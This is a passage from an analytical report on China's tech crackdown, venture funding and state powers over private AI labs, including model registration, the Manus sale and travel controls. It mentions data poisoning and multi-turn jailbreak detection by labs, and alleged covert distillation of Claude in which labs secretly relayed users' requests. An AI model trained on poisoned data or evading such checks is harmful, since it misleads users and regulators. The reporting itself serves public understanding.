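Judging by total funding in 2021, the crackdown does not seem to have frightened investors away. Venture investment in China reached $130.6 billion that year, about 50% more than the $86.7 billion of 2020, according to data from the research firm Preqin in a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times. Many investors stopped investing in the summer, when regulators were acting against one company after another, but they resumed within weeks.

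Investors also changed which industries they funded. Chinese semiconductor start-ups received $8.8 billion in 2021, more than six times as much as American ones, and biotechnology received $14.1 billion, ten times the 2016 figure. Angelo Yu, whose company Pix Moving develops self-driving vehicles in Guiyang, used to struggle to interest investors in such an expensive and slow business. Yu said that after the crackdown on internet companies, the only question was the company's valuation.

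This is good evidence for the rival account, in which Beijing used the crackdown to steer money towards technologies it preferred. It is also compatible with Rong and colleagues' results, since funding can leave platform industries and still rise in total. But American venture investment also reached a record in 2021, of $296.6 billion, so Chinese funding might have grown even faster without the crackdown. The move into chips also began before the crackdown and gathered pace in 2018, after Washington banned exports of American technology to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment.

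More money for favoured industries doesn't necessarily lead to more innovation. As investors abandoned internet companies, they competed for the same few deals in the favoured industries and pushed up valuations. Some joked about "PPT companies", start-ups that had only a PowerPoint presentation. Tsinghua Unigroup, once China's leading hope in semiconductors, collapsed in 2021 after years of state support and heavy borrowing.

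### Was the problem antitrust, or the way China enforced it?

Competition enforcement is supposed to help new companies by stopping large ones from excluding them, and there is evidence from America that it does. In 2013 the US Justice Department closed four of its seven regional antitrust offices to save money, which left companies in some states further from the officials who policed them. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (Wentian Zhang, 2024) used the closures to study more than 10,000 start-ups. Those now further from an office received about $683,000 less venture money a year, a fall of 17%, and later applied for fewer patents. The number of newly funded start-ups fell by 11.8% more in the affected states than elsewhere. The effect was greatest in industries that a few large companies dominated.

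Powerful platforms can discourage new businesses in China as well. In *Platform economy and missing entrepreneurship*, Pan, Shi and Zhang (2025) studied a government programme that brought e-commerce to rural counties at different times. New business registrations fell by about 4.6% where the programme arrived. It is therefore surprising that Rong and colleagues found that restraining the platforms hurt Chinese founders.

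The American regional offices, however, mostly investigated price-fixing, rigged bids and similar conduct by local firms, so closing them removed routine enforcement that start-ups had relied on. China's enforcement was a sudden campaign against its largest technology companies. Some of China's guidelines also affected how investors get their money back. If platforms cannot easily buy start-ups, early investors have fewer ways to sell, and this would be true under American rules too.

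Share prices can help separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of uncertainty about it. An event study compares how a company's shares moved after an announcement with how they would have been expected to move given the rest of the market. In *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*, Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025) estimate that Alibaba's shares lost between 8% and 18% relative to the market when the competition investigation began in December 2020. When the regulator announced a record fine the following April, the shares rose by as much as 9%, apparently because investors had feared something worse.

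The fine was 4.2% of the value Alibaba lost around the two announcements and 1.8% of the value it lost over the whole investigation. In comparable studies, fines made up about 16% of the loss in the European Union and 13% in the United States. In any country, lost monopoly profits and damage to a company's reputation can make the total loss much larger than the fine. But Alibaba's investors also had to consider Ant's troubles and what Beijing might do next.

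Two studies found that antitrust enforcement affected technology companies' share prices more in China than in America or Europe. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value*, studied internet platforms from 2010 to 2022. In China, the start of an investigation reduced the target's value and raised its competitors' value, and the end of the investigation had the opposite effects. American and European actions against American platforms had only minor effects. Chou and Wang, in *The antitrust crackdown on big tech*, found that the Chinese crackdown cut share returns substantially, while enforcement in America and Europe had no significant effect.

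The economists explain the difference in ways that seem to conflict. Khoo and colleagues blame uncertainty in China, where the competition law gives little guidance on how to set a penalty and politics may influence the outcome. Shan Zhao, who worked on the study by Huang and colleagues, argues in *Regulating big tech in China* that outcomes are more uncertain in America and Europe, because cases take longer and companies can go to court. Both may be right about different kinds of uncertainty. When China opens a case, investors can be fairly sure that the company will suffer soon, but they don't know how badly. When America opens one, investors learn little, because the case may come to nothing after several years.

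Alibaba's profit margins and its spending on research and development also fell significantly after the penalty. Monopoly profits may have been paying for the research, in which case an effective penalty could have reduced research spending even under a slow and predictable legal system. But Alibaba's accounts alone are weak evidence of the penalty's effect, because the company also faced stronger competitors and the rest of the crackdown. Khoo and colleagues tried to allow for these influences by comparing the company with a "synthetic Alibaba" built from similar companies, and concluded that the case reduced Alibaba's gross profit margin by 7% to 9%. They did not make the same comparison for research spending.

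The evidence suggests that the way China enforced its rules did much of the harm. Alibaba's shares recovered some of their value once investors knew the penalty, which suggests that the penalty itself was not their main concern. Rong and colleagues also think that uncertainty deterred investors in start-ups, although they did not measure its effect separately. Their study cannot show what would have happened if China had introduced the same rules slowly.

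An ordinary law with a notice period can evidently deter investors too, so the campaign's abruptness may not explain its whole effect on investment. China passed its Cybersecurity Law in November 2016 and gave companies until June 2017 to prepare. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou compared venture deals in China with those in nearly 70 other countries. They found that deals in Chinese internet and software companies fell by at least 8% after the law passed and at least 11% once it was in force. The number of deals by Chinese investors did not fall, so mainly foreign investors withdrew. The law seems to have done less damage than the events of 2021.

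Enforcement has continued in a calmer form. By the end of 2024 the market regulator had made 107 decisions against digital platforms and imposed fines of more than 22 billion yuan, according to the competition-policy publication ProMarket. All but five of the decisions concerned mergers that companies had failed to report, and the fines on Alibaba and Meituan made up nearly all of the total. In December 2025 the regulator promised to continue its routine supervision of platforms, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Antitrust Oversight of Online Platforms* (2025). Venture funding rose sharply the following year. The rise is consistent with investors tolerating routine enforcement, but enthusiasm for AI might have overcome their doubts anyway.

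### How many start-ups disappeared?

In September 2024 the *Financial Times* published figures, which became famous, showing a fall in the number of new start-ups in China from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, and 260 in 2024 up to that point (Fortune, 2024). A Beijing executive told the newspaper that the whole industry had "died before our eyes". The figures came from IT Juzi, a Chinese company that tracks start-ups and their investors.

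IT Juzi's founder, Wen Feixiang, rejected this reading of the data. He explained in Xu (2024), *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year*, that the company selects which firms to include and often records new ones late. By 2024, a start-up founded in 2018 had had six years to enter the database, while one founded in 2023 had had a year at most. According to Abt's *A New Peak of Disinformation*, a fiercely partisan attack on the newspaper, the investment specialist Glenn Luk made a similar objection. The reporter, Eleanor Olcott, replied that IT Juzi was China's leading source of data on start-ups and covered almost every field that interests venture investors.

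Rong and colleagues' data support Wen. For the two years from February 2020, they found 7,484 new companies in IT Juzi and 19,196 in a rival database, Jingzhun. IT Juzi was therefore listing less than 40% as many new companies as its competitor years before the figure for 2023 caused alarm.

Counts of new companies can make investment look healthier than it was. Li Jinxiang, founder of the data company Rhino Data, told Yicai that about 10 million companies were formed in 2023, 48% more than in 2018. That total must include many ordinary small businesses, so it is a poor measure of technology investment. Li's count of companies that received private investment is more useful. It was 12,666 in 2023, 36% lower than in 2018. Only about 30% of those companies announced the investment. Li thought this made the market look worse than it was, because manufacturers and energy companies had less reason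 to seek publicity than consumer apps did.

A fall of a third is serious, but the crackdown does not account for all of it. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou show that the number of Chinese venture deals began to drop in mid-2018, when the trade war with America started. There may also have been too many start-ups already. *China estimate and debate of the day* (2024), a post on the American economics blog Marginal Revolution, pointed out that government generosity had inflated the earlier numbers, but still called the decline bad.

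### Funding after 2021

Venture investment in China fell steeply after 2021. In *DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model*, Groenewegen-Lau cites Crunchbase data that put it at $33 billion in 2024, after a fall of 32% in a year. Europe's total was $51 billion, although China's market had been one and a half times the size of Europe's in 2020. The $33 billion is not directly comparable with Preqin's $130.6 billion for 2021, because the two data companies count differently. Groenewegen-Lau mentions the crackdown as one of several causes, along with slow growth, the technology war with America and the loss of foreign investors. Since about 2020 Beijing had insisted on Chinese ownership of strategic technology companies, and in 2025 Washington banned American venture funds from investing in Chinese AI.

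AI did not escape the worst of the decline in investment, even though it was one of Beijing's favoured technologies. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) shows this using data from the research firm PitchBook.

| Year | Venture funding for Chinese AI companies | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $16.5 billion | 958 |
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | 1,408 |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | 1,170 |
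| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 1,019 |
| 2024 | $11.0 billion | 917 |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 1,013 |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | 286 |

Funding fell by two-thirds between 2021 and 2023, while ChatGPT led American investors to spend far more on AI. The platform guidelines are very unlikely to have caused most of the decline. AI was not among the 41 exposed industries, and Rong and colleagues' data end in January 2022, before the decline began. If the crackdown contributed, it probably did so indirectly, by making investors wary of Chinese technology in general or by weakening the platform companies as investors. ByteDance, for example, closed its strategic investment department in January 2022.

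Investment in early-stage AI companies fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, while investment in larger companies held up better. An established lab could raise money even in bad years. Moonshot raised $1 billion in February 2024, close to the bottom of the market, and another $700 million in January 2026 at a $10 billion valuation. Founders who had not yet proved themselves were the most likely to suffer, and a few of them might have built well-known labs if they had found funding. DeepSeek avoided the problem because Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for it.

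Chinese investors then rushed back. AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan (about $45 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to IT Juzi figures in Yicai's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). IT Juzi's totals are far higher than PitchBook's, but both show a steep rise. Cong Yonggang of Fosun Capital, an investment firm, complained that start-ups now quoted investors different prices for signing within three days, a week or a month. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) gave a slightly more restrained account of the market as a whole, describing the first half as a return to levels last seen in 2022.

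The recovery has been concentrated heavily in AI and robotics. Investors put about 936 billion yuan into private Chinese companies in the first nine months of 2026, 27.5% more than a year earlier, according to state television figures in TMTPost's *前三季度中国股权投资市场投资超9300亿元，AI与机器人领域投资暴涨超200%*. AI and robotics received more than 400 billion yuan of this, up 212%. These figures imply that investment in everything else fell by roughly a tenth.

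Some of the new money comes from the state. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018. KPMG (2026) expected government capital and official support for priority industries to help sustain the market, but noted that mainland stock exchanges remained selective about companies with sensitive technology. Private investors have also been competing hard for AI deals, even in the year that Beijing blocked the sale of Manus to Meta. Political risk has not stopped them from investing in AI when they expect large profits, though it may affect which founders they choose and how they plan to sell their shares.

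## What powers does the Chinese state hold over a private AI lab?

The Chinese state has a great deal of power over AI labs it does not own. The Cyberspace Administration decides which chatbots the public may use and can investigate a lab without going to court. Officials can follow a company's plans from the inside through small shareholdings and Communist Party organisations, and state investors can attach conditions to their money. Some of these powers threaten a founder much more than others.

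### Golden shares

The Party leadership proposed "special management shares" in 2013 for state media companies that were becoming commercial businesses. Officials later extended the idea to private internet firms that carry news and video. The buyer is usually a company linked to a fund that the Cyberspace Administration controls, and the stake is typically 1%.

ByteDance is the best-known AI developer in which the Chinese state holds a small stake and a board seat. In April 2021 a state-owned company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed a former employee of the internet regulator as one of its three directors. A shareholder with 1% would ordinarily have no board seat, but the state gained a third of the board's votes. The other two directors can still outvote the state's appointee, so the state's influence depends on what the appointee may veto and whether the others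 would dare to overrule an official. Even without a veto, the appointee learns of the company's plans early.

ByteDance has said that it needed the arrangement to get a Chinese news licence and that TikTok is not affected. The subsidiary runs Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, so the state was probably more interested in news and video than in AI models. In January 2023 a state fund similarly took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Officials could justify such stakes in chatbot companies on the same grounds, since people increasingly get their news from chatbots. But officials already have a say over a chatbot's answers before its public release, so they may see little need for a board seat.

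### Party organisations

The Party's constitution requires a workplace with three or more full members to form a Party organisation, and company law obliges employers to let it operate. The Party has about 100 million members and recruits at the leading universities, where AI labs also hire, so all but the smallest labs are likely to reach the threshold. According to official figures, 73% of private companies had a Party organisation by the end of 2017.

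A Party committee has less formal power in a private company than in a state-owned one, where it discusses and decides major business questions. In a private company, it promotes Party policy, oversees compliance with the law and leads the trade union, but it has no general right to choose the chief executive or approve the budget. Its informal influence may be greater than its formal power, because a senior manager often serves as Party secretary and can pass on the Party's wishes as a colleague.

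In April 2018, when ByteDance's main AI product was the software that recommended articles and videos, regulators permanently closed its popular joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi, for vulgar content. Zhang Yiming, the founder, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen the Party's work inside the company and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The pressure came from the regulators, and the case does not show that the company's Party committee could have forced the change by itself.

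### Registering a model

According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a lab must make two filings with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. It files its algorithm with the central regulator and its generative AI service with the regulator's provincial office. The requirement covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general-purpose chatbot. A business that only builds an app on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler registration with the local office.

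In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance on the safety assessment. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, many of them political. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate sample of questions it should answer, so a lab cannot pass by building a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

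DeepSeek completed the process, and its chatbot was among the 346 services on the register at the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By 31 October 2026 the register held 1,245 services and 955 apps built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator added 133 services in September and October, including three that run on mobile phones and one designed to imitate a human companion.

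These figures suggest that registration keeps few Chinese chatbots off the market, though they leave out failed applications and products that companies never submitted. Delay may be the greater burden. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* puts the usual wait at two to five months, and a new model can be out of date within a year. Labs can keep working while they wait, because the register does not cover internal use or overseas operations. The register also generally does not show new versions of a model, so outsiders cannot tell how closely officials review each update.

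Registration is the most predictable of the state's powers, but the regulator still has considerable discretion because it decides which answers are acceptable and how long a case takes.

### The 2026 enforcement campaign

The Cyberspace Administration enforces its rules partly through campaigns, in which its local offices all look for the same few offences at once. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) describes the AI campaign that began on 30 April 2026 as the latest in an annual series. The previous year's campaign lasted three months, and Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the new one will last four.

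Chen and Cash reported for Reuters that the campaign had two phases. In the first, officials looked for unregistered models, weak safety checks, unlabelled AI-generated content and "data poisoning", which means planting false or harmful material in the data a model learns from. The second phase dealt with misuses of AI, such as spreading false information, impersonating others or harming children.

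The regulator published its first results on 6 July. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They also removed over 6 million pieces of content, penalised 26,000 accounts and took down nine open-source datasets. The first phase of the 2025 campaign dealt with about 3,500 products. Some of the roughly fourfold increase must reflect the larger number of AI products on sale.

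The announcement names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax as examples of companies that had tightened their controls, not as offenders. DeepSeek had added software to detect malicious samples in its training data. Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking, and Zhipu had built a model to catch users who disguise a forbidden request over several turns of conversation. MiniMax was blocking attempts to write computer viruses. The regulator also praised Huawei for checking that the AI apps in its app store were registered.

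The campaign mainly affected small apps and individual accounts, while the large labs helped to enforce the rules. This is a fairly comfortable position for a founder, though it makes the lab responsible for its users' behaviour.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

The Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot in September, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cited people with knowledge of the matter. The regulator acted after Anthropic published a 154-page account of misuse of its models on 10 September.

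Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation, which means training their own models on the output of a stronger one, in this case Claude. According to the report, Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests meant for its Kimi model to Claude through fraudulent accounts, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests across 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. It says DeepSeek did much the same to selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools.

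| Lab | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it | What Anthropic says the lab did with its users' conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million, May to July 2026 | No relaying alleged |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million, May to July 2026 | Forwarded requests to Claude and showed users its answers |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million, over 14 days in July 2026 | Did the same to selected users |
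| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million, over 17 days in June and July 2026 | No relaying alleged |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000, over 20 days in March and April 2026 | Saved conversations and replayed them to Claude |

The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, allegedly obtained Claude's answers through intermediaries. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reselling service behind a shell company.

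Some of the forwarded requests contained surveillance data on a single person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities. A Moonshot customer had uploaded the data, and Anthropic thinks that customer was probably linked to the Chinese military. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek, which passed their requests to Claude. If the allegations are true, both labs were sending Chinese security data to an American company without telling their customers.

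The regulator summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of these examples, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). The Russian state news agency Sputnik, relaying Western reports, said officials went to the two companies' offices and questioned executives and staff. As of 22 September, when Stan wrote, the regulator had not decided on any penalty and neither company had commented.

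The choice of targets suggests that Beijing was worried about the leak, not the copying. By Anthropic's account, Alibaba ran by far the largest distillation campaign, but the regulator did not focus on it. Nor did it focus on Xiaomi, which allegedly also replayed its users' conversations, many of them from a service popular with Americans and Europeans. The regulator seems to have cared most about data belonging to the Chinese state. Anthropic's account needs some caution because the company competes with these labs and drew its evidence from its own records, but Chinese officials evidently took it seriously enough to act within two weeks.

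An inquiry of this kind can seriously harm a company. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing firm DiDi listed in New York, the same regulator opened a data-security review and ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app, although no court had ruled against the company. A year later it fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. Stan points out that the regulator can withdraw an AI product in the same way.

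Most governments would investigate a company that had sent police data to a foreign rival, so it would be wrong to treat the Claude inquiry as punishment for success. But the case shows how quickly a lab's standing can change. In July the regulator praised DeepSeek's handling of data, the same month in which, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek was secretly forwarding requests.

### State money and the fear of interference

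State investors were already important before the AI boom. About half of the investors in Chinese venture capital and private equity funds between 2015 and 2019 had some government ownership, according to *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023). Those investors had put in about $99 million each on average, six times as much as the others.

In March 2025 state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) into Zhipu, an AI lab based in Beijing. DeepSeek has also taken state money. Cities compete to attract promising technology firms, and a lab with several offers can refuse the worst terms.

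A founder may still prefer to avoid state money. Ordinary investment records cannot show this preference because they include only completed deals. Colonnelli and colleagues found that government-owned fund managers and government investors worked together 61% more often than they would have by chance, but this could be because private managers refused the state's money or because they were never offered it. Government investors are also richer than other investors, which makes them more attractive for reasons unrelated to the state.

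The economists therefore ran an experiment in late 2019 with Zero2IPO, a Chinese company that collects data on investment funds and introduces fund managers to investors. They invited 1,600 managers, and 688 took part. Each manager rated 20 invented investors from 1 to 10. A computer assembled the investors' profiles at random from realistic details such as size, location and age. Some profiles included a sentence linking the investor to the government, for example that a state-owned firm had set it up, while others described it as private or gave no indication either way. The economists told managers to assume that the investor already wanted to work with them. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

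The experiment assigned government links to investors at random, so a consistent difference in ratings must come from the links. Managers rated investors with links lower. The average manager would give up nearly $70 million to avoid such an investor, about 7% of the $1 billion that the typical firm in the experiment managed. The whole effect came from private managers, and it was strongest among those with the best records. Partly state-owned managers did not mind the links.

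The main reason was fear of political interference. Investors in a fund are supposed to leave the choice of companies to the manager, but government investors often want more control. They may steer money towards a favoured company, district or industry, or push for safe projects that produce results before an official's next promotion. Suppose a city puts 30 million yuan into a fund of 100 million and requires the manager to invest one and a half times its contribution, or 45 million, locally. The city has supplied 30% of the money but decides where 45% of it goes. If the city has few good start-ups, the manager would have to back weak ones.

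Managers gave the same reason in follow-up surveys. They also complained, less often, that government policy might change and that state investors employed officials instead of investment professionals. The economists found that the evidence did not fit the alternative explanation that managers knew less about government investors.

Local governments were an exception, since managers did not dislike their money and may even have slightly preferred it. Managers disliked central government agencies most. A local government can speed up permits and cut taxes, which matters a great deal to a young company, so its help may make up for its interference. Managers who invested in new technology industries disliked government money more than those who invested in industries the state dominates, where political connections are more useful.

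The experiment measured ratings rather than actual deals, and the managers who answered ran larger and more successful firms than average. It also took place before the crackdown and before private funding collapsed after 2021. A manager who could turn down the state in 2019 may have had no choice by 2023. Most importantly for AI, the study covered fund managers rather than lab founders. Founders face the same risk of interference, but they also need computing power, electricity and permits that officials can help provide.

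The central government has accepted part of the criticism. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up investment funds merely to attract businesses, and encouraged them to lower or drop local investment quotas. It also said officials should judge a fund on its overall record instead of punishing each loss. If local governments follow this guidance, state money should become less intrusive, but they will have to give up one of their main reasons for investing.

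### Do government funds help or hinder new companies?

Studies of government venture funds in China appear to contradict each other. One study of 280 cities found that the funds discouraged the creation of new firms overall, while a 2026 paper found that they attracted private money.

Both could be right, because private investment can rise while the number of new firms falls. Suppose private investors in a city normally put 2 million yuan into each of 50 new companies. A government fund then offers to invest alongside them in robotics, so they put 20 million yuan into each of six robotics firms instead. Private investment has risen from 100 million to 120 million yuan, but it has gone to six companies rather than 50. The people who would have founded the other 44 may never start them.

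The studies may also differ because governments choose where to invest. A city with few start-ups has more reason to create a fund, which would make funds look harmful even if they did no damage. A fund that picks companies that private investors already admire would appear to attract private money even if it had no influence. Careful researchers try to correct for both problems, but it is hard to do so completely. Some of the money that looks private may also come through partly state-owned firms, since Colonnelli and colleagues found that the state owned part of 39% of fund managers.

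They also found that state investors favoured government-owned managers, whose median return was about 23% a year, against 31% for other managers. This is one reason plentiful state money might produce few successful companies, although governments may accept lower returns in exchange for jobs or strategic technology.

The result about private money is probably more relevant to frontier labs. A lab such as Zhipu needs very large sums, and a state investor's support can reassure private investors that officials approve of the company. The result about new firms matters more for unknown founders. If state funds concentrate money in a few favoured companies, China could have well-financed leading labs but fewer challengers.

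### What are the state's assurances worth?

The government has tried to convince founders that the crackdown is over. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Jack Ma and the heads of Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi. Xi told them this was a good time for private companies to show what they could do. He promised to deal with unpaid bills and with arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures of property. He also reminded them that those who grew rich should help bring about common prosperity.

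Xi had said similar things to entrepreneurs at a comparable meeting in November 2018, when he called private business people "our own people". Ant's listing collapsed almost exactly two years later. The 2025 meeting was still a real change from the hostility of 2021, and the choice of guests showed that Beijing now valued AI founders. But because such invitations can restore confidence, Xi can also damage it by leaving people out.

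China has put some protections for private companies into law, which should make them harder to reverse. The Private Economy Promotion Law, the country's first general law on the private sector, took effect on 20 May 2025. It promises private companies equal access to markets, finance and public contracts, and lets them take part in major national research projects. Officials must not use criminal or administrative powers to interfere in ordinary commercial disputes. When they seize property, they must distinguish a company's assets from those of its owner or the owner's family. The law also limits raids by police from other regions, some of whom had travelled across China to seize assets from rich companies. But it confirms the Party's leadership and the role of Party organisations inside private firms.

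The law's enforcement provisions are weaker than the protections it promises. When an agency breaks the law, a higher authority can order it to stop and can discipline the officials responsible. A company can also sue under China's existing administrative law. But the law creates no independent body to hear founders' complaints, and the courts answer to the Party. A founder therefore has a reasonable chance of winning against a county police force that wants money, because the central government also wants to stop such behaviour, but a very small chance of overturning a decision made by the central government itself.

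In 2025 the government shortened the list of industries in which it restricts investment from 117 items to 106, and the justice ministry began a campaign against abusive inspections and fines. These measures help ordinary businesses most. The new law did not stop the Cyberspace Administration from questioning DeepSeek and Moonshot, or other authorities from blocking the sale of Manus and requiring some AI founders to ask permission to travel. National security and data laws give officials separate grounds for acting against AI companies, and the new law leaves those powers in place.

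## Why does China restrict where AI founders travel and to whom they sell?

Chinese officials fear losing the country's best AI researchers, and the unpublished methods they know, to the United States. In 2026 they made Meta give up a start-up it had already bought, and they issued new rules on outbound investment, travel and technology exports. They also began requiring some employees of private AI companies to ask permission before going abroad, although only unnamed sources have described this practice.

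### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans a task and carries it out using other software. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, developed the early version, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. A related Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., was set up in about 2023 and became Manus's official developer.

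Manus launched in March 2025. That spring the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, and a Benchmark partner joined its board. In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees and said that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million. On 29 December it announced that Meta was acquiring it. Neither company disclosed the price, which press reports put at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

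Ten days later China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exports, data and investment. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays accounts from three unnamed sources. Meta said that month that the deal was legal and that it expected a good outcome.

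On 27 April the commission prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. Its statement was one line long, as Crellin (2026) noted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The sale had closed in December, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office while the startup's founders remained in China.

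Manus told its users on 11 August that it was separating from Meta and would operate independently again. Some of the data created under Meta's ownership would be deleted, so users had to back it up and restore it themselves.

### How China undid a finished deal

China's authority over the deal was not obvious, because Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, a Singaporean one. But China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", and security review measures that took effect in 2021 let officials examine a foreign investor's purchase of control over a business with key technology. In Chambers' reconstruction, officials treated Manus as a single project that had begun in Beijing and later changed its legal address, which made Meta an indirect buyer of a Chinese business. The decision's wording supports this reading, since it refers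 to the Manus "project" and not to shares in the Singapore company, but officials published no reasons.

The same measures allow officials to reverse a completed sale. If they find that a past investment affects national security, the buyer must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment. The parties cannot appeal to a higher authority or a court. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the Manus case the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

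None of the other laws that the commerce ministry mentioned in January led to a public finding. The technology export rules would have been a weak basis for blocking the sale, because the closest entry in the export catalogue then in force covered only speech recognition and AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages.

China could not directly enforce its order in Singapore or California, so it needed Meta and the founders to cooperate. The ban on the founders' departure probably helped secure that cooperation. The Chambers analysis says the process was less abrupt than it looked, because the measures let companies consult officials, change their plans or accept conditions before a final decision. It infers that talks had probably failed by April. That is plausible, but any talks after March took place while the founders could not go home.

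The sale was easier to reverse on paper than in practice. The former owners can take back their shares and engineers can delete data, but people who have worked inside Meta for several months cannot forget what they learned, and neither can their colleagues there.

Chinese commentators disputed the suggestion that Beijing wanted to keep its AI companies at home. One example is *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster. Officials seem to have objected to a company that used Chinese engineers to build a product, moved its legal home and then sold everything to a large American company, a practice lawyers call "offshore washing".

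### From advice to exit approval

The travel controls began as advice. In early March 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said there was no outright ban, but executives in sensitive industries were supposed to visit the United States and its allies only when necessary.

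DeepSeek faced particular scrutiny because its R1 model had attracted worldwide attention two months earlier. Insiders said employees who worked on its models had to hand in their passports. In Zhejiang, the home province of DeepSeek's parent company, officials screened potential investors before letting them meet the managers. The Decoder could not establish whether the passport rule came from the company or the government, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected.

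In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the controls had spread to other private companies. Nusca (2026) relayed in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that people doing advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. They included founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear whether officials chose people by seniority or by the work they did. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that engineers gave their passports to their employers, on the grounds that they might know state or commercial secrets. Managers of state-owned companies and some academics had faced similar rules for years, but applying them to private firms was new.

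By September, officials were telling some founders and executives in AI and semiconductors that their spouses and children needed approval too. 黃 notes that this was not a total ban and that it was unclear whether it covered the families of all restricted staff. Bloomberg's sources expected Beijing to extend the restrictions to more people over time.

The published measures and the reported ones are easy to confuse, partly because they appeared in the same few months.

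| Date | Measure | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | Passports held and investors screened at DeepSeek | Unnamed sources |
| March 2026 | Two Manus founders barred from leaving | Unnamed sources |
| April 2026 | Sale of Manus prohibited | Published decision |
| April 2026 | AI companies told to refuse American money without clearance | Unnamed sources |
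| May 2026 | Exit approval at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms | Unnamed sources |
| 1 July 2026 | Outbound investment regulation | Published law |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit and entry regulation | Published law |
| September 2026 | Exit approval for some spouses and children | Unnamed sources |
| 16 October 2026 | Registration of some technology exports | Published order |
| 16 October 2026 | Longer technology export catalogue | Published draft |

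Several news organisations with their own sources have described travel controls since 2025, so the controls very likely exist. Details such as who decides on requests and how often they are refused are much less certain.

### The rules on investment and travel

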